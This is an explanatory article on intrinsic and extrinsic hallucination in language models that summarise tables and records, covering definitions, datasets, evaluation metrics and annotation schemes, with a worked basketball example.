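# Extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination in language models fine-tuned to summarise structured data

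## How language models turn tables and records into summaries

Data-to-text generation produces prose from structured data, such as tables, JSON records, time series, or sets of subject–property–object triples. Its uses include weather forecasts, sports reports and medical diagnostic reports. A summary selects and condenses the data instead of restating every field. Most recent systems are language models, either prompted to do the task or fine-tuned on examples of data paired with text. They write fluently, but some of their statements have no basis in the data. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. A hallucination is intrinsic if the data contradict it and extrinsic if the data neither support nor contradict it. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, give the example of a summary generated from a patient information form,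 where an invented detail could endanger the patient.

In older systems, one component chose which facts to report and another put them into words, usually with rules or templates that experts wrote by hand. A neural language model does both at once, one word at a time, so there is no separate list of chosen facts to inspect.

### Structured data as a string

In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) describe a database as a set of records, each with a type, an entity and a value. For example, a record with the type POINTS, the entity Russell Westbrook and the value 50 means that Westbrook scored 50 points. Triples work in much the same way, and a Wikipedia infobox is a set of field–value pairs about one subject.

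Take an invented basketball game between Northport and Eastvale:

| Team | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northport | 28 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 102 |
| Eastvale | 30 | 24 | 20 | 22 | 96 |

Other fields give Northport's season record of 18 wins and 5 losses and the 31 points scored by its player Reyes. There is no field for venue, attendance or age. Together, the fields are the source, which is the structured data that a model receives for one summary.

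A language model cannot take in a grid. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so someone has to flatten the table into a string first (the literature also says "linearise"). JSON is a common choice:

```
{"teams": [
  {"name": "Northport", "wins": 18, "losses": 5, "pts_qtr1": 28,
   "pts_qtr2": 22, "pts_qtr3": 25, "pts_qtr4": 27, "pts": 102},
  {"name": "Eastvale", "pts_qtr1": 30, "pts_qtr2": 24,
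   "pts_qtr3": 20, "pts_qtr4": 22, "pts": 96}],
 "players": [{"name": "Reyes", "team": "Northport", "pts": 31}]}
```

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) presents data from a real game between Orlando and Miami in nearly this form, with a couple of dozen more fields for each player. The same facts can be written in other formats. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) use fixed rules to convert each set of triples in their training data into JSON, CSV and Markdown, so that the model is trained on the formats it will be given in use. The strings can get long: a weather forecast in their test data averages 3,294 tokens, compared with 122 for a set of encyclopedia facts.

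Flattening keeps the facts but not the layout. In the grid, Northport's 22 sits directly above Eastvale's 24; in the string, several other numbers come between them. How much of the table to include also matters a great deal, as Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) found with Wikipedia tables in *ToTTo*. When they gave a model the entire table along with the page and section titles, it scored 26.8 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap explained below. With the titles and only the relevant cells and their headers, it scored 43.9, even though it had less of the table's information.

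### Next-word prediction and fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Internally it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of them all. The probability of a whole text y, given a source s, is the product of the steps:

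p(y | s) = p(y₁ | s) × p(y₂ | s, y₁) × p(y₃ | s, y₁, y₂) × …

*Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* (Lebret, Grangier and Auli, 2016) used a small network of this kind, which took a fixed number of previous words as context and could also copy words from the table. Current models are transformers. They are far larger and are pretrained on huge amounts of general text before being fine-tuned on tables. Some, such as T5 and BART, have an encoder that processes the source and a decoder that writes the summary. Others, such as Llama, have only a decoder, which takes the source as the start of a string and continues it. The product formula holds for both designs.

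Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on one task. The training set consists of pairs, each made up of a source and a reference, which is a text that a person wrote to go with that source. For each pair the training procedure computes a loss,

L = −log p(reference | source),

and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make it smaller. Because the log of a product is a sum, the loss is the total of −log p over the words of the reference. If the model gives the next reference word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms); at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. Most of the pressure therefore falls on the words the model found surprising.

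The loss measures how well the model predicts the reference, without checking whether the reference is true. A phrase in the reference that no field supports therefore counts as much as a score taken from the table. Song and colleagues (2026) use the same loss but replace the references with texts written by a larger model.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids this by freezing the pretrained weights and training a small correction to some of them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The dimension they share, called the rank, is small. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 for it holds 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. QLoRA saves more memory by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits each.

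In *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation*, Mahapatra and Garain (2024) updated all the weights of four T5 and BART models, each with under a billion parameters, and used QLoRA for models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. They trained all the models on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card. QLoRA trains added adapter weights instead of the model's original weights, but it uses the same loss, which does not account for whether the source data supports the reference text.

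### The datasets

Wiseman and colleagues introduced the RotoWire dataset, which pairs about 4,900 summaries of NBA games with the games' statistics. Professional writers produced the summaries for fantasy-basketball players. A summary averages 337 words and a game has 628 records, so most records go unmentioned. WikiBio, from Lebret and colleagues, is much larger and simpler. It contains 728,321 Wikipedia biographies, with each article's infobox as the source and its first sentence as the reference. The writers in both datasets did not work from the tables, and their texts include facts that the tables lack.

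Parikh and colleagues built the ToTTo dataset to avoid descriptions that include facts missing from the table. Each of its 120,761 training examples has a Wikipedia table, a few highlighted cells and a one-sentence description. Annotators started from a real Wikipedia sentence and deleted whatever the table did not support. From a sentence about the sprinter Gabriele Becker, for instance, they deleted the mention of a German under-23 title and kept the mention of the 1995 World Championships.

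WebNLG takes its sources from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) describes 25,298 source-reference pairs, and a later release has about 40,000. One source has three triples giving John Blaha's birth date, birthplace and occupation, and its reference is one sentence expressing all three. Because nothing needs to be left out, WebNLG tests wording and accuracy but not selection, so it is a summarisation dataset only in a loose sense.

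QUINTD-1 and RAGTruth are test datasets without human-written references. The best-known results on them come from prompted models, which receive instructions and the data but are not fine-tuned for the task. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, collected QUINTD-1 from public web services. It covers weather forecasts, phone specifications, ice hockey games, health charts and Wikidata facts, with 100 development and 100 test inputs in each domain. They collected new data because the standard benchmarks may already be in models' training data. *FreshTab*, by Onderková, Platek and colleagues, generates new test sets from Wikipedia tables on demand for the same reason.

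*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of model outputs in which annotators marked the hallucinated words. Its data-to-text part covers 1,033 restaurants and nightlife venues from Yelp. Six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, each wrote an overview of every venue, which gave 6,198 responses. The source for each overview is a JSON record with fields such as parking, WiFi and outdoor seating, plus up to three customer reviews. The reviews are ordinary prose, so the source is only partly structured.

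### Decoding, and a summary with mistakes in it

A trained model outputs probabilities for the next token, and a decoding strategy uses them to produce text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling picks a token at random, weighted by probability. Suppose that after "Northport (18–" the model gives 5 a probability of 0.7 and 4 a probability of 0.2. Greedy decoding always writes 5, while sampling writes 4 in about one run out of five, even though the source lists 5 losses.

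A setting called temperature divides the scores before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of 5 against 4 rise from 3.5 to 1 to about 12 to 1. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total; with a total of 0.9, both digits would remain candidates here. Beam search, which Mahapatra and Garain used with a width of five, keeps several partial texts at each step and returns the one with the highest overall probability. All of these methods choose among words to which the model already assigns high probability, without checking them against the source.

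Now suppose that a fine-tuned model, given the Northport data, writes this:

> Northport (18–4) beat Eastvale 102–96 before a sold-out crowd. They led at half-time and outscored Eastvale by 10 after the break.

To check the summary, a reader has to break it into claims, statements that can each be checked by themselves.

| Claim | What the source holds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Northport beat Eastvale 102–96 | Totals of 102 and 96 | Right |
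| Northport's season record is 18–4 | 18 wins, 5 losses | Wrong |
| The crowd was sold out | No attendance field | The source cannot settle it |
| Northport led at half-time | 28 + 22 = 50 against 30 + 24 = 54 | Wrong: they trailed by 4 |
| Northport outscored Eastvale by 10 after half-time | 25 + 27 = 52 against 20 + 22 = 42 | Right |

The margin of 10 is not in any field, but it is correct because it can be calculated from four numbers that are. "They" must mean Northport, since "they" outscore Eastvale in the same sentence. The summary omits Reyes's 31 points, which most game reports would include. The error in the season record is realistic; Ji and colleagues illustrate hallucination with a summary that gives the Houston Rockets' record as 18–4 when the table has 18 wins and 5 losses.

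### BLEU and entailment models

Checking claims by hand is slow, and for years researchers mostly scored outputs by their overlap with a reference. The standard measure is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, designed for machine translation. It counts how many of the output's single words, word pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the reference, and expresses each count as a fraction pₙ. The score is

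BLEU = BP × exp(¼ log p₁ + ¼ log p₂ + ¼ log p₃ + ¼ log p₄),

which is the geometric mean of the four fractions times a brevity penalty BP. The penalty is 1 for an output at least as long as the reference and falls below 1 for a shorter one, because otherwise a system could score well by writing only the few words it was sure of. In Papineni (2002), a short account of the method, single-word matches stand for adequacy and longer matches for fluency.

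If the reference is "Northport beat Eastvale 102–96 after trailing at half-time", an output that changes "trailing" to "leading" is false but still matches 7 of 8 words, 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 2 of 5 runs of four, for a BLEU score of 0.59. The sentence "Eastvale lost 102–96 to Northport despite leading at half-time" is true but scores 0 because it shares no run of three words with the reference. Real evaluations average over many texts and often use several references for each source, which makes the scores less extreme, but the weakness remains. Wiseman and colleagues concluded that BLEU mainly rewards fluent writing, and Parikh and colleagues noted that an output can differ from its reference by one word and mean something quite different. BLEU also does not compare the output with the source, so a model scores higher when it reproduces an unsupported phrase from the reference.

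An entailment model measures more directly whether a claim agrees with its source. It is a classifier for natural language inference (NLI). It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns three probabilities that add up to 1: that the premise supports the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Given the premise "Northport have won 18 games and lost 5" and the hypothesis "Northport have lost 4 games", a good model puts nearly all the probability on contradiction. Given the same premise and the hypothesis "The game was sold out", it should favour neutral.

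Researchers train most of these models on pairs of ordinary sentences. To use one on a table, they usually first turn the fields into short sentences, which become the premise. The classifier can then check the season record by comparing two numbers. To check the half-time claim, it would have to add 28 to 22 and 30 to 24 before it could compare anything.

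## The two kinds of hallucination and the cases that strain the distinction

The usual definition today comes from Ji and colleagues, who sort claims by their logical relation to the source. Write D for the source and c for a claim in the summary. "D entails c" means that c must be true if everything in D is true. Then:

- c is supported if D entails c;
- c is an intrinsic hallucination if D entails not-c;
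- c is an extrinsic hallucination if D entails neither.

These three categories correspond to the three outputs of an entailment model. One example is a record with two fields, a hotel's name (Pickwick Hotel) and its price range (moderate). Saying that the hotel is expensive is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the price field. Saying that it is in San Diego is extrinsic because the record has no location field.

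The claims about the Northport game sort as follows:

| Claim | Relation to the source | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Northport beat Eastvale 102–96 | D entails c | Supported |
| Northport's season record is 18–4 | D entails not-c | Intrinsic |
| The crowd was sold out | D entails neither | Extrinsic |
| Northport led at half-time | D entails not-c | Intrinsic |
| Northport outscored Eastvale by 10 after half-time | D entails c | Supported |

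Checking the 10-point claim requires arithmetic and a fact that is not in the table, that half-time comes after the second quarter. Strictly, then, the test is whether D and some shared background knowledge together entail c, and people disagree about how much background to allow. A reader commenting on Ehud Reiter's *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (2025) gave a medical example. An annotator needs some medical knowledge to see that a record listing type 1 diabetes supports the claim that the patient depends on insulin, while a record listing type 2 does not.

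A task can also have stricter rules than entailment. The prompt in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) forbids the model to infer anything beyond what the triples literally state. The 10-point claim would break that rule, although it is not a hallucination.

### Three definitions with the same names

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used the two words differently. They studied one-sentence summaries of news articles and called any span of words hallucinated if the article did not support it. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents terms or concepts from the article, while an extrinsic one adds material that the article does not contain. They suspected that intrinsic errors come from the model's poor internal representation of the input, and extrinsic ones from a decoder that makes little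 use of the input and writes like an open-ended language model.

The two definitions often agree, but they conflict on a summary of one article that Maynez and colleagues used, about the Conservative politician Zac Goldsmith being selected as a candidate for mayor of London. The summary, written by one of the models, called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". In the article, Khan is Goldsmith's likely Labour rival and Boris Johnson is the current mayor. Maynez and colleagues class the phrase as intrinsic because it reuses the article's own terms. However, the claim is extrinsic by the logical definition, since the article neither confirms nor rules out that Khan had once been mayor.

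Another model wrote about "Nigel Goldsmith". The name Nigel is not in the article, so Maynez and colleagues count it as extrinsic. By the logical definition it is intrinsic, because the article gives the candidate's name as Zac. This assumes that the phrase refers to the same man. If a reader took Nigel Goldsmith to be another politician, the article would not contradict the name.

| | The source contradicts the claim | The source leaves the claim open |
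|---|---|---|
| **Material from the source** | "Reyes scored 31 for Eastvale" | "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" |
| **New material** | "Nigel Goldsmith" | "A sold-out crowd" |

Maynez and colleagues (2020) classify a hallucination by whether it misuses material from the source or adds new material, while Ji and colleagues classify it by whether it contradicts the source or cannot be verified from it. In summaries of tables, the two definitions are particularly likely to disagree about wrong numbers. A season record of 18–4 for a team with 5 losses is a standard example of an intrinsic hallucination, but if no field has the value 4, the 4 is new material and the 2020 definition arguably makes the error extrinsic. Wrong digits are a basic kind of error in these summaries, so the choice of definition could move many errors from one count to the other.

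A third usage became common with chatbots. When a user asks a question without attaching a document or table, there is no source to compare the answer with. *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs* (Weng, 2024) therefore defines the extrinsic kind relative to the pretraining data, as a stand-in for knowledge of the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data. An example is a description of the book collection of a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses a still broader definition, "inconsistent with training data or reality".

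Bang and colleagues also define "intrinsic" differently, to cover both content that contradicts the input and content that the input doesn't support. The claim of a sold-out crowd is extrinsic under the usual definition but intrinsic under theirs. It may also be extrinsic under theirs, since training data collected before the game cannot contain its attendance.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) classifies all of RAGTruth as "intrinsic", even though RAGTruth labels baseless information separately from conflicts with the evidence. The paper warns that differences in results between benchmarks partly reflect differences in how they define hallucination.

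### Faithfulness, factuality and a source that is wrong

Ji and colleagues define faithfulness as consistency with the source, which makes it the opposite of hallucination. Factuality is agreement with the world. Some researchers have used the source as the standard of fact, in which case faithfulness and factuality mean the same thing.

Bang and colleagues give an example in which a factually correct answer is an intrinsic hallucination. A document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris, which contradicts the document. Bang and colleagues distinguish factuality from faithfulness to the source because checking factuality requires an outside authority, which can be hard to find and is sometimes controversial, while checking faithfulness requires only the source.

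Structured data can also contain errors. If Northport lost 4 games but someone typed 5 into the database, a summary that gives the record as 18–5 would be faithful to the data but false, and one that gives the correct record, 18–4, would be unfaithful. The definition still labels both summaries clearly, but users can no longer rely on the label to decide which one to trust.

An inconsistent source is a harder case. If the total field for Northport were 103 while the four quarters still added up to 102, the source would both support and contradict "Northport scored 102". In classical logic, an inconsistent set of premises entails every statement, so every claim would be both supported and an intrinsic hallucination. In practice, someone has to decide which field to believe before anyone can label the claims.

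### What a gap in the data means

Suppose a summary of the game credits 12 points to a Northport player called Okafor, who is not in the source data. Whether this hallucination is intrinsic or extrinsic depends on how one interprets Okafor's absence from the data.

Database researchers interpret a missing fact in two standard ways. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) explains them with a set of film facts in which no link connects Leonard Nimoy to *Star Wars*. Under the closed-world assumption, the missing link means that Nimoy did not star in the film. Under the open-world assumption, it means only that the data do not show whether he did.

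The claim about Okafor is an intrinsic hallucination if the list of players is complete and an extrinsic one if the list is partial. Reyes scored 31 of Northport's 102 points, so players missing from the list must have scored the other 71. The list is therefore partial, and the claim is extrinsic. Most tables don't contain figures that allow this kind of check.

Completeness can also turn an extrinsic claim into a supported one. "Reyes was the game's top scorer" is extrinsic if the list of players is partial, because a missing player may have scored more. The source supports the claim if the list is complete and everyone else on it has fewer points. The same is true of most claims that contain "only", "none" or "the highest".

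Real sources are often complete in some fields and not in others. A full box score lists everyone who played, but if it has no injury field, it isn't evidence that nobody was hurt. The local closed-world assumption handles this by treating some kinds of fact as complete and leaving the rest open. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests language models on this choice. It gives a model the same facts, rule and question under open, closed and local closed-world assumptions, and changes only the lines that state which kinds of fact are complete. In the open-world version, the right answer is "unknown" for anything the model can neither find nor derive.

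RDF, the standard format for triples, uses the open-world assumption, so the lack of a triple about John Blaha's marriage in a WebNLG source is not evidence that he was single. Tables and JSON records have no such convention, so unless a dataset's instructions cover missing facts, each annotator has to guess whether they are false or just unknown.

### Rounding, units and vague words

Most readers would accept "Northport scored about 100 points" for a score of 102, but not "Northport scored 100 points". It is sensible to read each number at the precision the sentence implies. Some cases remain doubtful. If the source gave a season average of 101.6, "102 points a game" would be strictly false, though few editors would object.

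Whether a table supports a claim can depend on the units. Onderková and Dušek, in *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation*, point out that a temperature of 20 is higher than one of 60 if the first is in Celsius and the second in Fahrenheit. They are building a tool to find such unstated assumptions. It turns a table into facts in the logic language Prolog, and a language model translates each claim into a query. If the query fails, the model proposes an extra assumption that would make it succeed.

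Onderková and Dušek tried the tool on human-written claims from LogicNLG, a benchmark of table descriptions that involve counting and comparison. It verified about 80 per cent of them. They then checked 20 possible cases of a missing assumption by hand. Ten were badly formed queries, six were errors in the human-written claims, and four depended on an unstated assumption. In one of the four, the years were BC and so ran backwards, and in another, the last row of the table was a total.

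Another of their examples is the claim that the racing driver Felice Bonetto drove two cars. The table lists a Maserati, an Alfa Romeo 159A and an Alfa Romeo 159M. If the two Alfa Romeos are different cars, the table lists three and the claim is an intrinsic hallucination. If they count as the same car, the claim is supported. This is early work on a small sample, but the claims came from people, so unstated assumptions are not unique to language models.

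Vague words are harder still. It is unclear whether Northport's win was "dominant", because the team won by 6 after trailing at half-time and no field gives a threshold for dominance. Reiter describes a similar case in which readers disagreed about whether a basketball team's "frontcourt" had done most of the damage, because some counted three players as frontcourt and others two. Another example is a tourist attraction described as "close" when it is 10 km away.

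One possible rule is to call a vague claim supported if it is true on every reasonable reading, intrinsic if it is false on every reasonable reading, and extrinsic otherwise. Under this rule, "dominant" is supported for a 40-point win, intrinsic for a defeat, and extrinsic for Northport's win. The rule is usable, but it puts "dominant" in the same class as "sold-out", even though an attendance figure would settle whether "sold-out" is true and no extra data would settle whether "dominant" is.

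People often disagree on such judgements. In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition on detecting hallucinations, the annotators were split on 29 to 32 per cent of the items. The outputs were translations, paraphrases and definitions, not summaries of tables, and the annotators only had to decide whether each one was a hallucination, not which kind.

### Causes and likely guesses

Suppose a summary explains that Northport won because they tightened their defence after half-time. Eastvale did score less in the second half, 42 points against 54 in the first, but the source doesn't include the reason. Eastvale may have missed easy shots. The drop in scoring is supported and its stated cause is extrinsic, so it makes sense to split the sentence before labelling it. If the supposed cause never happened, as in "Northport won because of their half-time lead", the claim is intrinsic.

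Some causal claims can be supported with little more than arithmetic. "Northport won thanks to the second half" is a fair description of a team that trailed by 4 at half-time and then outscored its opponent by 10. Sports reports also contain causal claims that need more than arithmetic, and a single label for "causal claims" would treat both sorts alike.

The source can also make a claim probable without making it certain. A player who scores 31 points was very likely in the starting line-up, but the source does not entail that. Entailment has no degrees, so this claim is labelled extrinsic, just as a wild guess would be.

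### Van Deemter's synthesis and the problem of omission

A summary can also fail by leaving something out, which neither kind of hallucination covers. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, includes omission in the same scheme by testing entailment in both directions. This builds on Dušek and Kasner (2020), who called it hallucination when the output does not follow from the input, and omission when the input does not follow from the output.

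Van Deemter's example is an input with three facts about a place x: it is a restaurant, the food is Italian and the price is low.

| Type | Does the input entail the output? | Does the output entail the input? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: well matched | Yes | Yes | "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" |
| 1: too weak | Yes | No | "x is an Italian restaurant" |
| 2: too strong | No | Yes | "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" |
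| 3a: independent | No | No | "x is a veggie restaurant" |
| 3b: contradictory | No, it entails the opposite | No | "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" |

The scheme also works for numbers. If the input is "above 22 °C", the output "above 21 °C" is too weak, "above 23 °C" is too strong, "below 25 °C" is independent and "below 22 °C" is contradictory.

The older schemes each merge two of these types. Dušek and Kasner's labels both 3a and 3b as hallucination plus omission, so it doesn't distinguish an invented detail from a contradiction. Ji and colleagues' definition classes both 2 and 3a as extrinsic, which obscures that type 3a outputs also omit information. Van Deemter adds two unusual cases. An output can be true whatever the input ("x is Italian or not"), which is a special case of type 1. It can also contradict itself ("a veggie steak restaurant"), which falls under type 2 because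 a contradiction entails everything.

The full scheme fits only tasks in which the text should express every fact in the input. A good summary omits facts on purpose, so it is of type 1. Van Deemter accepts this and holds that a summary should still follow from its source, but that the test for omission should count only the most important facts. Logic does not determine which facts those are. In the Northport summary, omitting Reyes's 31 points is a fault but omitting the third-quarter score is not, even though both omissions make the text logically weaker in the same way.

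The distinction is also harder to apply to longer texts. A text with one contradicted claim contradicts the source, so the Northport summary as a whole is of type 3b. That label does not show that the summary also contains an invented crowd and two correct claims. For anything longer than a sentence, labelling each claim separately is more informative. Claims of types 0 and 1 are then supported, 2 and 3a are extrinsic, and 3b is intrinsic.

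Van Deemter has several remaining doubts:

- The scheme registers that a text has added or lost information, but not how much. It also ignores the topic, so "The cat is on the mat" is in the same class as "x is a veggie restaurant".
- Readers understand more than the literal words. A forecast of "wall-to-wall sunshine" is fine for a sunny day, but a literal-minded checker would find no walls in the data.
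- It is unclear whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 °C.
- Silence can mislead. People who hear a forecast with no mention of a hurricane will assume that none is coming.

He also leaves open how to treat probable guesses, which came up in a pilot study where experts labelled commercial advertisements. He encouraged the annotators to accept gratuitous praise such as an "amazing atmosphere", because nobody could easily prove it false in court. He admits that this means judging whether a claim is true instead of whether it follows from the input.

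Calò (2026) later applied a logic-based scheme to real data-to-text output and found it feasible but not straightforward. The work is reported in *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language*, a doctoral thesis that van Deemter co-supervised.

### Severity, and true statements that mislead

Reiter objects that all of these definitions treat a claim as either a hallucination or not. In a summary of a medical consultation, a false statement that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, while a false statement that the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not. A system that hallucinates more can therefore be better if fewer of its hallucinations do damage. Some evaluation schemes already grade errors by severity. One for machine translation has three levels (major, minor and neutral), and one for tourism grades errors by their impact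 on the business.

Whether a hallucination is intrinsic or extrinsic does not determine how serious it is, so counting each kind does not measure the number of serious errors. Writing 18–4 instead of 18–5 is intrinsic and mostly harmless, while an invented injury to Reyes would be extrinsic and could cost a fantasy-basketball player money.

Reiter also wants a statement to count as a hallucination if it leads the reader to a false belief, even when it is literally true. In one example, a game report states that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points, and the next sentence adds that Isaiah Thomas scored 15. Both numbers are right, but most readers would assume that Thomas also played for the Grizzlies, when he played for the other team.

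The example is convincing, and the logical definition can cover it if the checker interprets each sentence in context, as van Deemter also recommends. The checker then tests the claim "Thomas scored 15 for the Grizzlies", which the source contradicts. The general rule is harder to apply because it depends on what readers will infer, which varies from reader to reader.

### Hallucination as inaccurate world modelling

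A proposal from December 2025, revised in June 2026, tries to replace the competing definitions with one. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that a hallucination is a sign of an inaccurate model of the world, visible in what the system writes. To apply the definition, an evaluator has to specify three things:

- a reference world W, which fixes what is true for the task and may be a document, a database or a simulation;
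- a view V, the part of that world that the model can see;
- a conflict policy P, which settles which information wins when two pieces disagree.

Given these, every claim is true, false or unknown. An output hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false.

In the summarisation example, TechCorp has revenue of $2.1 billion against expectations of $2.3 billion, but the summary states that revenue exceeded expectations. The article is the reference world, the model sees all of it, and the policy is that no outside knowledge may override it. The claim is false in that world, so it is a hallucination. Judging a model on the Olympics-on-Mars document requires choosing a policy first, because Paris is a hallucination only if the document takes precedence over real-world knowledge.

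The largest change for data-to-text generation is that unknown claims do not count as hallucinations. If the Northport data is the reference world and is not assumed to be complete, the claim of a sold-out crowd is unknown and therefore not a hallucination. Extrinsic hallucinations would disappear from the count. If the evaluator instead declares the data complete, as Liu and colleagues do with the article in the TechCorp example, the claim arguably becomes false and counts as a hallucination. The answer to the closed-world question therefore now determines whether a claim is a hallucination, where before it determined only which kind.

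Liu and colleagues respond to three rival views of hallucination. Some researchers treat it mainly as overconfidence and would train models to express uncertainty. Liu and colleagues reply that a model can estimate its uncertainty well and still fail a task because its representation of the situation is incomplete. Others expect better document retrieval to solve the problem, but a model can misread what it retrieves. A third group doubts that a single definition is useful in practice, since summarisation, question answering and software agents each have their own remedies. Liu and colleagues answer that a shared framework helps predict which remedies for one task will work for another.

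They also concede that the framework leaves choices to the evaluator, including how to split a text into claims and how to treat hedged ones. It works best as a checklist, because an evaluation with a stated W, V and P is easier to interpret, whichever names it uses for the errors.

### Are true additions acceptable?

Suppose a model adds the correct name of Northport's arena from parametric knowledge. This is an extrinsic hallucination by the usual definition, but researchers disagree about whether it is also a fault.

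Maynez and colleagues argue that extrinsic hallucination need not be an error. People who write summaries draw on their own knowledge, and a sports report benefits from some colour and context. In their London example, the article never gives the year of the mayoral election, but the journalist's own summary includes "2016", and so does the output of a fine-tuned GPT model. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions if they improve the summary and are true given the document and background knowledge.

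Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a true addition can make a text more informative. But they report that most researchers treat extrinsic content with caution, because a checker cannot verify it from the source, and that tolerance for it is very low in data-to-text generation. The GPT summary with the correct "2016" illustrates the risk, since it also included a Conservative MP, "Zac Goldwin", who does not exist. A reader with only the article could not tell that one addition was right and the other wrong.

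The case for Maynez and colleagues' position depends on how often the additions are true. They found that over 90 per cent of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, which is a strong argument against that position for the models of that time. The figure does not transfer directly to current systems or to tables, because those models date from 2020 or earlier and summarised news, and because the paper counts as extrinsic some cases, like "Nigel Goldsmith", that the source contradicts.

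The kind of data also matters. A model may well have learned the name of a famous arena in training, but any detail it adds about last night's attendance or a private medical record is a guess, because it cannot have learned those facts. Much structured data is new or private, so the stricter position is the safer default for it.

*Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (2023) compromises in its annotation rules by excusing an addition as a "reasonable inference" if the human-written reference also contains it. Annotators can apply this rule consistently, but the verdict then depends on what one writer happened to include, so the sold-out crowd would be excused if the original reporter had mentioned it.

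A cleaner solution is to add the wanted background to the source. If the record has a field for the venue, the model can name the arena, the claim is supported, and anyone can check it.

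## How annotators classify errors and how often each kind occurs

Most people who check generated summaries mark the faulty words and sort them into categories such as "incorrect number" or "not checkable", rather than labelling them as intrinsic or extrinsic errors. Only some of these categories clearly match one of the two kinds of hallucination, which makes it harder to work out how often models contradict their data and how often they add to it.

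### Four labelling schemes

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, designed a scheme for basketball reports with six categories:

- **Number:** a wrong figure, in digits or words.
- **Name:** a wrong person, place, organisation or day of the week.
- **Word:** any other wrong word, such as "out-scored" for a team that scored less.
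- **Context:** a phrase that leads the reader to a false conclusion, as in the earlier example that seemed to put Isaiah Thomas on the Grizzlies.
- **Not checkable:** a claim that nobody can check, or that would take too long to check.
- **Other:** any remaining mistake.

Annotators using this scheme mark statements that are false in the real world, whether or not the source data covers them. In one example, a system with no data on future games writes that the Phoenix Suns will play their next game away against the Boston Celtics. The Suns' next game was at home against the Sacramento Kings, so an annotator marks a wrong word for the location and a wrong name for the opponent. A correct guess would not have been marked. Thomson and Reiter argue that users care more about truth than about agreement with a database. They also found this standard more practical, because people who know basketball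 can look up what happened without learning what data each system had.

*Error Analysis of ToTTo Table-to-Text Neural NLG Models* (Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, 2022) adapts the scheme to single sentences about Wikipedia tables. It adds a category for dates and one for damaged non-English characters, such as "Sanj" for the Japanese surname Sanjō. Its "other" category covers grammar, punctuation and strings of nonsense. It redefines "not checkable" to cover any detail missing from the input, even if an online search could confirm it.

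Kasner and Dušek use only four categories and compare the text with the data alone. Their instructions illustrate all four with a Nokia 3310 that comes in black, blue and grey and has a 320x240 display. A text that gives the display as 320x320 is incorrect. The statement that the phone is produced in Finland is not checkable. "Available in black color" is misleading because it suggests there are no other colours. A remark that the data seem incomplete goes under "other" because it has no place in a product description.

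For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues divided hallucinations into conflicts with the source and baseless information, and called each one evident or subtle. A wrong number is an evident conflict, while a word that changes the severity of what the source describes is a subtle one. An invented fact is evident baseless information, and an inferred opinion or mood is subtle. Two further rules affect the counts:

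- If a field is null and the model treats it as "no", the claim is baseless. A restaurant with a null value for outdoor seating may still have some.
- A claim that may well be true but is not in the source still counts as a hallucination. Annotators give it an extra tag, so that researchers who want to accept such claims can leave them out.

### How the categories relate to the two kinds

| Scheme | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Depends on the case | Neither |
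|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson and Reiter | – | Not checkable (mostly) | Number, name, word, context, other | – |
| Sundararajan and colleagues | – | Not checkable | Number, name, date, word, context | Other, non-English characters |
| Kasner and Dušek | Incorrect | Not checkable | Misleading | Other |
| Niu and colleagues | Evident conflict, subtle conflict | Evident baseless, subtle baseless | – | – |

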